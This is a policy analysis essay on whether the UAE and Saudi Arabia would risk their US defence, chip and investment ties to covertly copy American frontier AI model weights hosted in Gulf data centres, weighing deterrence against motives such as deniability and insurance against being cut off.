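# Whether Gulf governments would risk US relations to steal frontier model weights

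## Frontier models in Gulf data centres and what a host government could take

Since 2024, American technology companies have signed agreements to build and run large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Gulf governments provide land, electricity and much of the money. The companies provide chips, which need a US export licence, and in some cases the AI models that run on them. Both governments rely on the United States for defence and technology, and both trade heavily with China. These agreements can place model weights, which are among the most valuable files American companies own, inside buildings that belong to a foreign state or to a company close to one. A host government might copy the weights. Whether it would do so, knowing what it could lose in Washington, depends first on what the weights are and whether they are stored in the data centre.

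### Model weights, and why a copy works without its maker

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model does its task well. To run the model, software loads the weights into the memory of AI chips, converts a user's question into numbers, and calculates an answer piece by piece. This step, called inference, needs no help from the developer. People already run open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, without any contact with the companies that trained them.

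Besides the weights, a thief would need a few other things, chiefly the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, and software that runs the model at a tolerable speed. A machine that serves the model to customers normally has both, and a skilled team could rebuild much of what was missing. The thief could then run the copy independently, and the American company that developed the model could not cut off access to it the way it can close a customer's account or stop serving a whole country.

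Running a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, costs far more than storing it. If the model had a trillion weights and each took up one byte, it would fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An advanced AI chip has a few hundred gigabytes of fast memory, so even one working copy needs several chips, and more to hold the conversations in progress. That could be enough for a small team of analysts. Putting the model in every ministry would take thousands of chips, and training a successor would take far more. In *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, Soliman (2026) describes this grade of computing power as scarce because only a handful of firms and countries have the supply chains, money and expertise to build it.

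The Gulf states are about to have a good deal of computing power. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a preliminary agreement to export up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year to the UAE. About 100,000 of those would go to systems that G42, Abu Dhabi's state-linked AI company, operates itself, and the rest to American firms working in the country. Chavez expected the licences to require activity logs and give the United States a right of inspection. American inspectors may therefore be able to examine the chips on which the UAE could most easily run a stolen model.

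### The sites

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned site of 10 square miles with 5 gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 would build it, and several American companies would help operate it. Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers would be able to use the computing power.

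A week later G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. It is to reach 1 gigawatt and cost about $30 billion. The other 4 gigawatts may be built elsewhere. After Iranian attacks on data centres in the region, Emirati officials began changing the plan to a network of sites across the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. People familiar with the plan expected the first phase to continue with added protection, and G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

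Saudi Arabia's projects run through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Two of its deals differ in who runs the servers, which bears directly on the risk of theft. Amazon Web Services (AWS) will run them in an "AI Zone" worth more than $5 billion, while in a separate set of "AI factories" Humain will buy Nvidia chips, initially 18,000, and run everything itself. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. In September 2026 it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and said the work was on schedule despite the war with Iran, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Qatar's sovereign wealth fund backs a new company, Qai, which is to invest in AI infrastructure at home and abroad.

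The table follows Chavez's account of who controls what, as of October 2025. It includes a fourth project, Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42.

| Project | Who controls the building | Who runs the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 (UAE) | G42 | Microsoft, in its own enclave inside G42's data centres |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms, under the plan; G42 runs the facilities |
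| AWS–Humain AI Zone (Saudi Arabia) | No public information | AWS runs the cloud; Humain builds and runs language models on it |
| Nvidia–Humain AI factories (Saudi Arabia) | Humain | Humain |

If an American developer put its weights in one of Humain's own data centres, they would sit in a facility run entirely by a Saudi state company. Saudi officials describe these data centres as a place to train national models, so American weights may never go there. Stargate UAE is a harder case, because the research group Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns both the chips and the building, with OpenAI as the user.

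### What is running, and which models

Much less is running than the announcements suggest. In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* put the site's current capacity at zero, with 200 megawatts to follow in December and the full gigawatt around January 2028. These estimates rest on a satellite image from November 2025 and a comparison with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year behind schedule. The exact start date is uncertain, because *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, from the regional technology site tbreak, had already described Stargate UAE as starting to come online in phases.

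American models nevertheless run in the UAE. OpenAI offers to carry out the GPU part of business customers' inference entirely inside the country, according to its help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. (GPUs are the chips that run the model.) It makes the same offer only in the United States and Europe. The offer covers the GPT-5.6 family of models.

A GPU can run a model only once the weights are in its memory, so if GPT-5.6 runs on GPUs in the UAE, a working copy of its weights is almost certainly in the country. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not mention weights or name the data centre on the page. If Epoch AI is right that Stargate UAE had no capacity in November, the copy is in another building in the UAE, about which outsiders know less.

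OpenAI does not list its newer GPT-6 models for the UAE, so the country appears to host models a step behind the company's best. But OpenAI has expanded the list quickly. When the service opened, it ran only GPT-5.2, although the GPT-5.6 family was already on sale elsewhere. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page listed GPT-5.5 and one GPT-5.6 model, Luna, and the current version lists the whole GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI does not commit on that page to either offering its strongest models in the UAE or keeping them out.

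The customers include the host state. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and with the state oil company ADNOC, both of which rely on GPUs in the UAE, according to a state news agency article published in Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). One pilot, which checks food imports against government rules, is already in use.

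The question of theft from a Gulf site is still hypothetical for OpenAI's newest models, but very probably not for the generation just before them. Training a frontier model in the Gulf would put even more at risk, since the site would hold unfinished versions and training methods as well as the final weights.

### Four risks that are easy to confuse

Host-state theft is the covert copying of model weights by, or on behalf of, the government of the country where the data centre is located. Most published concerns about Gulf data centres are about other risks.

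The oldest worry is chip diversion, in which someone in the Gulf ships advanced chips on to China despite American export controls. An inspector can in principle detect this by counting chips, but a count would not reveal copied weights, because copying leaves the chips and the original file in place. A second worry is that a Chinese firm could rent chips in the Gulf over the internet and train or run its own models on them, without taking any American company's secrets. The remedy is to check who the customers are.

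China could also steal model weights from a Gulf data centre. The host government may well be a victim in that case, and it would have a strong incentive to help guard the site because a Chinese theft would damage its reputation as a safe place for American technology. A government that wants the weights for itself lacks that incentive to protect them. A host could also copy a model and then trade it to Beijing, which would combine the two kinds of theft.

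In a late 2024 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at the think tank RAND, expected weights to be "significantly harder to adequately secure" in data centres abroad. In the same article, Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, thought that China would find it much easier to steal models that companies trained there. He added that Gulf states could give China cloud access or train models on its behalf. All of these scenarios benefit China, and none involves a Gulf government stealing a model for its own use.

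The safeguards also focus mainly on China rather than the host government. The licence conditions Chavez expected would keep out Chinese technology and personnel. G42's agreement with Microsoft requires it to screen out Chinese customers, and the UAE has publicly pledged to Washington to prevent "diversion". Microsoft has also considered what it calls a vault within a vault, a physically and digitally separate space for chips and weights inside the larger data centre. Unlike the other measures, this would work against any intruder, including the host.

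### What hosting adds to a spy service's chances

A foreign intelligence service that wants weights from a data centre in Texas must break in through a network or recruit someone with access, and it must do so where American investigators have jurisdiction. A host government has an easier task because it decides who may enter the country and work at the site. Its officers can be near the machines without a cover story. It can also legally order the local companies that supply power, cooling, guards and maintenance to cooperate and keep quiet about it.

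In Abu Dhabi, the security services and the data centre's owner are unusually closely linked. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times. A demand from the security services could therefore easily reach the building's owner, though this is not evidence of an intention to steal.

Microsoft's agreement with G42 provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, so a dispute need not go before an Emirati court. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE and no public one for either Saudi project.

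Controlling the building would not by itself give a host government the weights. Under the plans for most of these sites, an American company runs the software and user accounts. It can encrypt the stored weights and hold the keys, and its staff may notice unusual activity. But the United States has less ability to investigate a theft abroad, as Pilz observed. He was discussing theft by China, and the problem is worse when the host is the suspect, because the local police would answer to the government under suspicion.

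### What might hold a government back

No government has yet been publicly caught stealing model weights. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large international group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. Reuters's September 2026 account of the Abu Dhabi campus, which covers missile strikes and building plans, mentions no theft either. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a company that discovers a theft may prefer to keep it quiet. The lack of confirmed cases also means there is no precedent for judging what a Gulf ruler would do.

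That leaves reasoning about deterrence, which means that a government gives up something it wants because it expects taking it to leave it worse off. The government would gain only what a copy of the model adds to whatever it can already buy. It would face a penalty only if Washington worked out who was responsible and then decided to act. If exposure is nearly certain, a modest penalty may be enough to deter theft, but even a ruinous one may deter very little if the ruler thinks nobody will ever know. Deterrence therefore depends on the ruler's own estimate of these odds, which may be wrong. If the gain is small because the government's officials already use the model, even a weak threat is enough.

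## The case that dependence on the United States deters theft

The United States helps defend the Gulf states, supplies their best chips and holds much of their money. The simplest reason to doubt that a Gulf ruler would order the theft of an American model is that no copy of a model is worth risking those ties.

The officials, executives and analysts who favour the Gulf projects come close to arguing that dependence on the United States would deter the host states from theft, but they mostly have China in mind. The argument here is therefore reconstructed from what they say about dependence in general.

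### What supporters of the deals say

In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, expected the chip deals to "deepen the region's reliance on American hardware and software" if Washington enforced tight security rules. To prevent the theft of weights, they recommend sealed-off storage, limits on how fast data can leave a site, unannounced building inspections and staff screening. But their plan also has Emirati intelligence agencies help the Americans check that the safeguards work. That would be a bad idea if the UAE wanted a copy of the weights, so the plan assumes that the UAE wants them kept safe, which is what the dependence argument is meant to show.

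Emirati officials say they have already committed to the United States. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," says Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, on the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. At a private dinner in June 2026, executives from Core42, G42's cloud company, and MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, discussed the partnership with American officials. According to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* (2026), speakers said the country had decided to "bet big on the U.S. AI stack", meaning American chips, cloud services and models together. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, stressed that outsiders must be able to verify the controls on this technology.

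Soliman (2025), in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, sees a "clear preference for the U.S. stack" in both governments' work with American companies and investment in American infrastructure. The National (2026) reported that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called the UAE "an incredibly important partner."

Most of these people promote the partnership for a living, so their confidence in Emirati intentions proves little. Some opponents of the deals accept the same premise, which is more telling. LCRS Politica's *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, a republished article that argues against moving AI development to the region, concedes that Beijing cannot make a significantly better offer and that Washington can therefore bargain hard.

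The strongest version of the argument is that a theft yields one version of one model, which its maker will soon replace, while good relations with the United States bring later versions, the chips to run them and protection from Iran. The government would also have to keep the theft secret for as long as those relations mattered, since a defector could reveal it years later. A cautious ruler could therefore decide against theft even if exposure seemed unlikely.

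How much force this has depends on what Washington could actually take away, and how quickly it would hurt.

### Defence

The UAE hosts American forces and has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, a status that only India held before it. The designation does not itself authorise any export, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), so losing it would mostly be a humiliation.

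The weapons and the daily cooperation matter more. The UAE and Saudi Arabia rely on American Patriot and THAAD systems to shoot down missiles, and both fly American fighter jets. The State Department can suspend arms export licences without notice. If it did, an air force could live on its stock of spare parts for months and strip some aircraft to keep others flying, but a country under attack may use up its interceptor missiles in days or weeks.

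In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026). A Gulf government waiting for more interceptors from the United States has a strong reason not to be caught stealing American model weights.

The United States could also impose smaller penalties than closing a base. In July 2026 the UAE and US Central Command set up a joint task force in Abu Dhabi, which uses AI for intelligence support and for protecting critical infrastructure. The United States could stop sharing information through it the same day. It could also restore the restrictions on American help for the UAE's drone programmes that it lifted in July. Closing a base would take much longer, and the United States would lose its position in the region.

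Saudi Arabia and Qatar could lose newer US security commitments. In autumn 2025 President Trump signed a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia. He also issued an executive order under which the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to US security. Neither is a treaty ratified by the Senate, so a president could withdraw from either without asking Congress.

A Gulf state could lose most if the United States withdrew its military protection, but that is also the hardest threat to believe, because a president would have to leave a partner exposed to Iranian missiles over stolen model weights.

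### Chips

A cut in chip supplies would do less immediate damage, but Washington has repeatedly used access to chips as leverage, and the Gulf states have responded.

Chips were slow to arrive under the May 2025 agreement, which set a quota of up to 500,000 a year. In October G42 was reportedly missing from the first approvals. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports a spokesperson saying that the company had the procedures to house and own such chips safely. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department approved 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. It adds that this was far fewer than the companies had wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years.

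The department reportedly gave its approval only after pressing the UAE to make the investments it had promised, and it attached security and reporting conditions. Humain had received some chips by December. Al Otaiba confirmed the first delivery to the UAE in May 2026, a year after the agreement.

If 35,000 chips fill 100 megawatts, the UAE's planned 5 gigawatts would need about 1.75 million chips, or three and a half years of the full quota. The number may be lower, since later chips will probably use more power each. Even so, American weights are reaching the country before most of the hardware it wants.

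Washington could stop new chip shipments at once. Chips already installed would keep working, but without Nvidia's repairs and software updates they would become less reliable and harder to use with new models. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so the installed chips would also fall behind, and each answer would cost more to produce than it costs competitors with newer chips. The UAE would be left with a partly filled campus and enough computing power for many government uses, but probably not enough to compete at the frontier. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, rightly describes pressure through chips and software as far more limited and conditional than an old-style oil embargo.

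The best evidence for the deterrence argument is what G42 has already given up to keep its access to US technology. The company once bought servers from Huawei, a Chinese technology firm that Washington has blacklisted. Late in 2023, its chief executive told Fortune (2023) that it would phase out such purchases. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, took a board seat and gained the right to audit how the company used its technology.

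By February 2026 G42 was building a monitoring system, called the common operating picture, to show American officials who uses the American chips in its clusters. The embassy describes it as a pilot that cryptographically tracks every piece of work on a cluster. Helberg called it voluntary, but G42 had good reason to take part. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, many American lawmakers had worried that the company might pass technology, potentially including model weights, to Chinese firms.

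These concessions show that G42 will make real sacrifices to get chips. They are weaker evidence about theft, because Washington could see and check each one. Washington can give a company credit for removing Huawei servers, but it can't credit a security service for a decision not to copy a file, or penalize it for copying one unnoticed. The monitoring system could help if it works as described, since running a stolen model on G42's own clusters would then be risky, but it would not cover chips elsewhere.

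### Investment

The UAE has invested over $1 trillion in the United States, according to the Commerce Department's Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The notice calls this direct investment, which normally means ownership of businesses, but so large a sum probably also includes shares and bonds.

A president can freeze a foreign government's assets by executive order, with immediate effect. The United States did this to Russia's central bank in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. A government that expects a freeze can easily sell shares and bonds, but it cannot move factories and data centres out of the country. Patel and colleagues reported that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, owned 82 percent of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries in May 2025, and that Core42 had a data centre in Texas and a larger campus in upstate New York.

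A freeze would be an extreme response to a theft by a partner. Slowing investment reviews would do much less harm to Washington's own interests. In May 2025 the Treasury Department announced a fast-track pilot for known foreign investors. The UAE had lobbied for it, according to minority staff on the Senate Banking Committee. Treasury could drop an Emirati fund from such a programme without making a public accusation. The fund's later purchases would take longer, and some sellers would choose another buyer. MGX, which holds stakes in American AI companies, would soon be affected.

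The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The Business Council estimated in 2026 that Emirati investors had put in over $100 billion in the first year and called the country ahead of schedule, although an even pace would be $140 billion a year. The UAE has also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home, according to Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy*.

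Supporters of the deals often cite these sums as proof of commitment, but American penalties can reach only what the UAE has already invested. The UAE can withhold the rest, which Washington hopes to receive. Of the Gulf's ties to the United States, investment is the one in which each side most clearly depends on the other.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. A country's group determines which goods need a licence. D:3 and D:4 are for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, while A:5 includes India, South Korea and European states.

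The change might have let almost any buyer in the UAE get AI chips without a licence, because in practice BIS enforces the chip licence requirement only for certain country groups, including D:4. BIS therefore made an exception to keep the requirement for the UAE alone, then exempted a list of named recipients. Some of these recipients can also use a broader permission, Strategic Trade Authorization, to buy certain military items, satellites and sensitive industrial goods without individual licences.

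| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
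| Other companies | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS approves them | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the State Department and the president's national security adviser. Separate rules on forbidden uses and users still apply to everyone.

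The first row matters most for host-state theft. The armed forces and other agencies are the most obvious users of a private copy of a frontier model, and they can now buy chips to run one without applying for a licence. They also avoid the conditions a licence can carry, such as the activity logs and inspections that Chavez expected for G42's chips.

BIS put the rule into effect the day it filed the text for public inspection. It held no comment period because export control law exempts such rules from the usual procedure. It could presumably reverse the rule just as quickly. The UAE's permission to buy chips is therefore much less secure than the buildings and power lines that depend on it.

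### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42's approval lapses on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS announces otherwise. If the two companies have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean registering in the United States, selling a majority stake to American shareholders, or both.

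Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be mostly American-owned. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that forming a new company in the United States was another option, but that they had made no final decision. G42 declined to discuss possible transactions, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. No deal had become public by early December, four months before the deadline.

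The deadline helps Washington because it lets American officials punish the UAE by doing nothing. Under most of the rule, they would have to withdraw a benefit and explain why. In G42's case, they could let the approval expire or leave an application unanswered for a while. This would be useful if they had a suspicion they could not prove or did not want to discuss in public.

A sale of G42 would change the position again. TNW calls ownership attractive because it is the only arrangement that does not need renewing. G42 might then keep its access for as long as Amazon or Microsoft keeps theirs, and Washington could no longer use the renewal deadline as a threat. But G42 would have owners and directors within reach of American courts, who would have their own reasons to keep Emirati security officers away from the servers. Abu Dhabi's willingness to consider giving up control of its leading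 AI company, whose chairman is the president's brother, suggests that it badly wants the chips. Even after a sale, the servers would still be in the UAE, and the government could still pressure the people who work there.

### Whether the rule gave the leverage away

Just Security argues that with the rule, the United States gave up control over computing power, one of its most valuable assets, without receiving new security commitments or visible concessions on China or Russia. It warns that protecting weights from cyber theft may become harder because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. The warning does not name a likely thief, but it applies especially to a host government.

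Core42's chief executive called some of the commentary on the US rule raising the UAE's export status inaccurate and said the rule would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the rule widens exceptions for BIS-approved recipients and leaves the underlying licence system in place. G42 also has its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it describes as approved under Commerce Department guidelines (AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*).

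Both sides are partly right, because Washington's control over chip sales differs by recipient. Just Security writes that companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips, but it does not mention that G42's approval expires in April. Washington kept a good deal of control over sales to G42 and the many companies still outside the list, but little over sales to the Emirati government beyond the power to rewrite the rule.

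Washington can grant a benefit without giving up leverage, although the critics treat the two as the same, because a government must have access to American chips before it can lose it. Before July, the UAE risked losing a promise that Washington had been slow to keep. It now risks losing a working permission that ministries and companies are planning around. The rule therefore raised what the UAE would forfeit if Washington caught it stealing. But it also reduced Washington's visibility, which is probably the larger loss if the concern is theft, because stealing is now less likely to be caught.

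The investment side of the bargain deters theft less than it appears to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says that the UAE reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American data centres. Those investments would benefit the American economy, but they would not make a theft in Abu Dhabi easier to detect.

The July rule did not help Saudi Arabia's Humain, which still needs American licences for its advanced chips. Each application gives Washington another chance to refuse or add conditions. Riyadh will no doubt ask for terms like the UAE's, as Just Security expects, and until it gets them it has a further reason to behave well.

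### Why future supply matters more than past deliveries

The United States cannot easily get a chip back once it is in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and the host government might seize chips that belong to American companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that nationalising data centres and combining their chips would not be straightforward, and recommended dividing supplies among several firms to make this harder. But a government that had already lost its American supplier would have fewer reasons not to attempt a seizure.

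Undelivered chips deter theft better than delivered ones. If the United States promised 500,000 chips a year for five years, a theft discovered in the first month would put almost 2.5 million chips at risk, compared with about 40,000 in the last month. If the United States had delivered everything at the start, a theft would put no chips at risk, and Washington would have to threaten to withhold something else, such as arms sales.

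Models also arrive in a steady stream, so a stolen copy would fall behind the new versions that paying customers receive. OpenAI or another developer could also stop placing new models in the country without waiting for Washington to act. That penalty would be quick, and painful for a government that has built its services on those models. Just Security mentions speculation that Gulf leaders wanted American AI projects partly to secure American protection after the oil age. If so, a theft that drove the companies out would undo that plan, which may be a larger loss than access to new models.

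A continuing supply of chips deters theft only if the government expects to keep receiving them. If G42's owners came to believe that Washington would cut them off in April 2027 whatever they did, they would start to see a copy of the weights as insurance. The same could happen if Abu Dhabi expected a new president or Congress to reverse the July rule. Threatening to withhold chips after a theft deters the UAE only if Washington also convinces it that the chips will keep coming if there is no theft.

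## The case that dependence does not reliably deter theft

Sceptics of the Gulf deals agree that the UAE and Saudi Arabia need the United States. But they doubt that this need would reliably deter a ruler from stealing frontier model weights, some of the most valuable files in the world, once they were in a building he controls.

### What the sceptics fear

The article that LCRS Politica republished first appeared in Foreign Policy in May 2025 and was written by Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, then fellows at the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that no amount of American technology or investment will make the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia fully trustworthy. They note that while both countries relied on Washington, the Emirati air force trained with China's in Xinjiang, and Saudi Arabia drew closer to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Dependence plainly did not stop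 either government from doing things American officials disliked, although both acted openly and suffered little for it.

They are concerned about theft by an adversary of the United States, to which secrets might leak from the Gulf. They would still let American companies build some data centres there with partners such as G42, but would keep the largest operations in the United States and limit Emirati companies to models a generation behind the best.

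On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who was starting an investment firm, warned that the rulers of an authoritarian country could copy weights much more easily once the cluster was on their soil. He compared this to getting a direct copy of the atomic bomb. He said they could also pass the copy to China or seize the chips. Even if they did neither, he expected hosting to give them "implicit leverage" over how the technology developed.

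Aschenbrenner's warning was about clusters that might train superintelligence, which he thought could exist within three to five years. He said the theft of GPT-4's weights would hardly matter, and he was content for the UAE to run last-generation models. OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 but not GPT-6 on Emirati soil, which is close to what he would have accepted. Dubach's review of his forecasts, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), finds that Washington has since loosened export controls, contrary to the security response he expected.

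Neither the article nor the interview explains in detail why a ruler who needs Washington would take the risk, so the reasons have to come mostly from older work on covert action, foreign investment and Gulf politics.

### A theft the government can disown

A security service that wants a model can use intermediaries instead of its own officers. It can pay a contractor to recruit a technician at the site, or buy the file from a criminal group that appears to have stolen it for money. If American investigators find the contractor, the government can call him a criminal and offer to help prosecute him. The UAE has had a suitable company in DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm that carried out hacking and surveillance. DarkMatter broke up after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* (2025).

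Washington might even help to keep a theft secret. A Lawfare review recounts that Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones during the Korean War, and that the United States found out but said nothing. The story stayed hidden until American intelligence documents came out about half a century later. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that the United States kept quiet for fear of escalation, because if the public had known, hawks at home could have demanded a wider war that neither government wanted. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Misperceptions of Covert Action*, the historians Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich use the term "implausible deniability" for a related Cold War pattern, in which each side often knew what the other was doing and both tacitly agreed not to publicise it.

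The US government and the developer might similarly keep a theft of weights quiet. An administration that wanted to keep its Gulf bases and investment deals might worry that, if the theft became public, Congress would demand penalties the administration did not want to impose. The developer would not want its investors to hear of the loss. A ruler who expected this silence would have less to fear from discovery.

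But Carson told E-International Relations that his theory covers limited wars with a real risk of escalation, and that other considerations often explain secrecy in peacetime. The United States and the UAE are partners, so Washington would not have its main reason for staying silent in Korea, which was to contain a war. American officials can also retaliate without saying anything in public, for instance by letting G42's chip approval lapse. Deniability protects a ruler from a public accusation, which matters most if he thinks Washington would act only under public pressure.

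Deniability is also harder to achieve in a data centre than on a battlefield. A host government's great advantage is physical access, but using it shortens the list of suspects. In Abu Dhabi, the same man oversees national security and chairs the company that owns the data centre. Stealing the weights over the internet would widen the list, but the host would give up most of the benefit of having the data centre on its soil.

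Blaming China might not protect the UAE, even though Americans debating weight theft already expect China to be the culprit. G42 gets its chips on the understanding that it keeps China out, so the UAE might still lose its next shipment if Washington believed that Chinese spies had stolen the weights from a server in Abu Dhabi. Hiring a thief is also risky, because he could keep a copy of the weights and sell it, or sell information about the theft.

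*Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2026), a mathematical model of covert action, helps show where deniability would work best. In the model, a government can reach a goal by a public action, which an audience sees, or by a secret one, which the audience dislikes and detects only some of the time. If detection is likely, the government rarely uses the secret method, and the audience does not suspect it when things go well. An Emirati ministry that openly buys American models could point to those purchases as an innocent explanation for doing well with AI. That explanation would provide little cover for theft on G42's monitored clusters, but much more on a ministry's own servers, which the July 2026 rule spares from licence conditions.

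### A copy as insurance against being cut off

A government that depends on a foreign supplier has a reason to want its own supply. The Carnegie Endowment's 2026 paper on computing power warns that a country relying on foreign providers for military AI might lose access in a crisis. The paper adds that countries cannot stockpile AI capabilities. Copying a model's weights would be the closest they could come to doing so.

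Gulf officials have had reasons to worry about the United States as a supplier. In late 2024 an Emirati official told the CSIS researchers that American export rules changed so often that real cooperation was nearly impossible. "As a partner we need stability," he said. China's Huawei was reportedly telling Emiratis at the time that slow chip approvals proved the Americans unreliable. In June 2026 Washington temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models. The move shocked Europe, according to Fried of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

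Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, wrote in 2026 that a middle power refused access to frontier models would face dire consequences for its security and need a plan B. It suggests a relationship with China that is credible enough to use as a bargaining chip. A ruler who agreed that he needed a plan B might prefer stolen weights, because he would already have them if access were refused.

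Insurance of this kind has an odd defect, which is that buying it makes the disaster more likely. A little arithmetic shows when it would still be worth having. Let p be the chance that Washington cuts the country off whatever the ruler does, and q the chance that a theft comes to light and causes a break. If a cut-off comes, the copy is worth V to him. A break caused by the theft costs him L, the value of the whole relationship, but only if the relationship would otherwise have lasted. Ignoring any use he makes of the copy while relations are good, theft pays if

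pV > (1 − p)qL.

Suppose theft has a 20 percent chance of ending a US relationship that would otherwise last, and the stolen copy is useful only if the US abandons the country anyway. A ruler who puts the chance of abandonment at 10 percent should steal only if the copy would then be worth at least 1.8 times the whole relationship, and no model is worth that much to a country under missile attack. If he puts the chance at 50 percent, the copy needs to be worth only a fifth of the relationship. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly dependence becomes a weaker deterrent as a ruler comes to expect abandonment.

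Abu Dhabi probably doesn't see things that way now, because the July rule gave it most of what it had asked for. Saudi Arabia, which still applies for licences, has more reason to worry. But Just Security warned that the decision might not survive a change of leadership in Washington, and that scrutiny would grow if Congress changed hands, which it did when Democrats won control in November 2026.

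A government would also have a reason to steal the weights before relations broke down. If it seized the data center afterward, it might find encrypted disks and chips with empty memory, since the American operator could shut the machines down and withhold the keys. So a ruler who wanted a copy as insurance would have to take it while relations were still good and he had the most to lose.

He could also insure himself openly. G42 told the CSIS researchers that it wanted its software to run on several makers' chips, and it was already the largest customer of the chip start-up Cerebras. This protects G42 if Nvidia has problems, but offers little protection against US restrictions, because Cerebras is also American and its chips fall under the same controls. Gulf investments in French companies offer better protection. MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris that will serve the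 AI developer Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in the quantum computing firm Pasqal. According to Just Security, both are attempts to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems.

### Bargaining power after the plant is built

The balance of dependence can also shift over time. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". Before a foreign company builds a mine or an oil field, it can go elsewhere, so the host government offers generous terms. Once the company has invested, it cannot move the mine or oil field. By then the government has also learned more about the business, and it asks for higher taxes, a share of the company or all of it.

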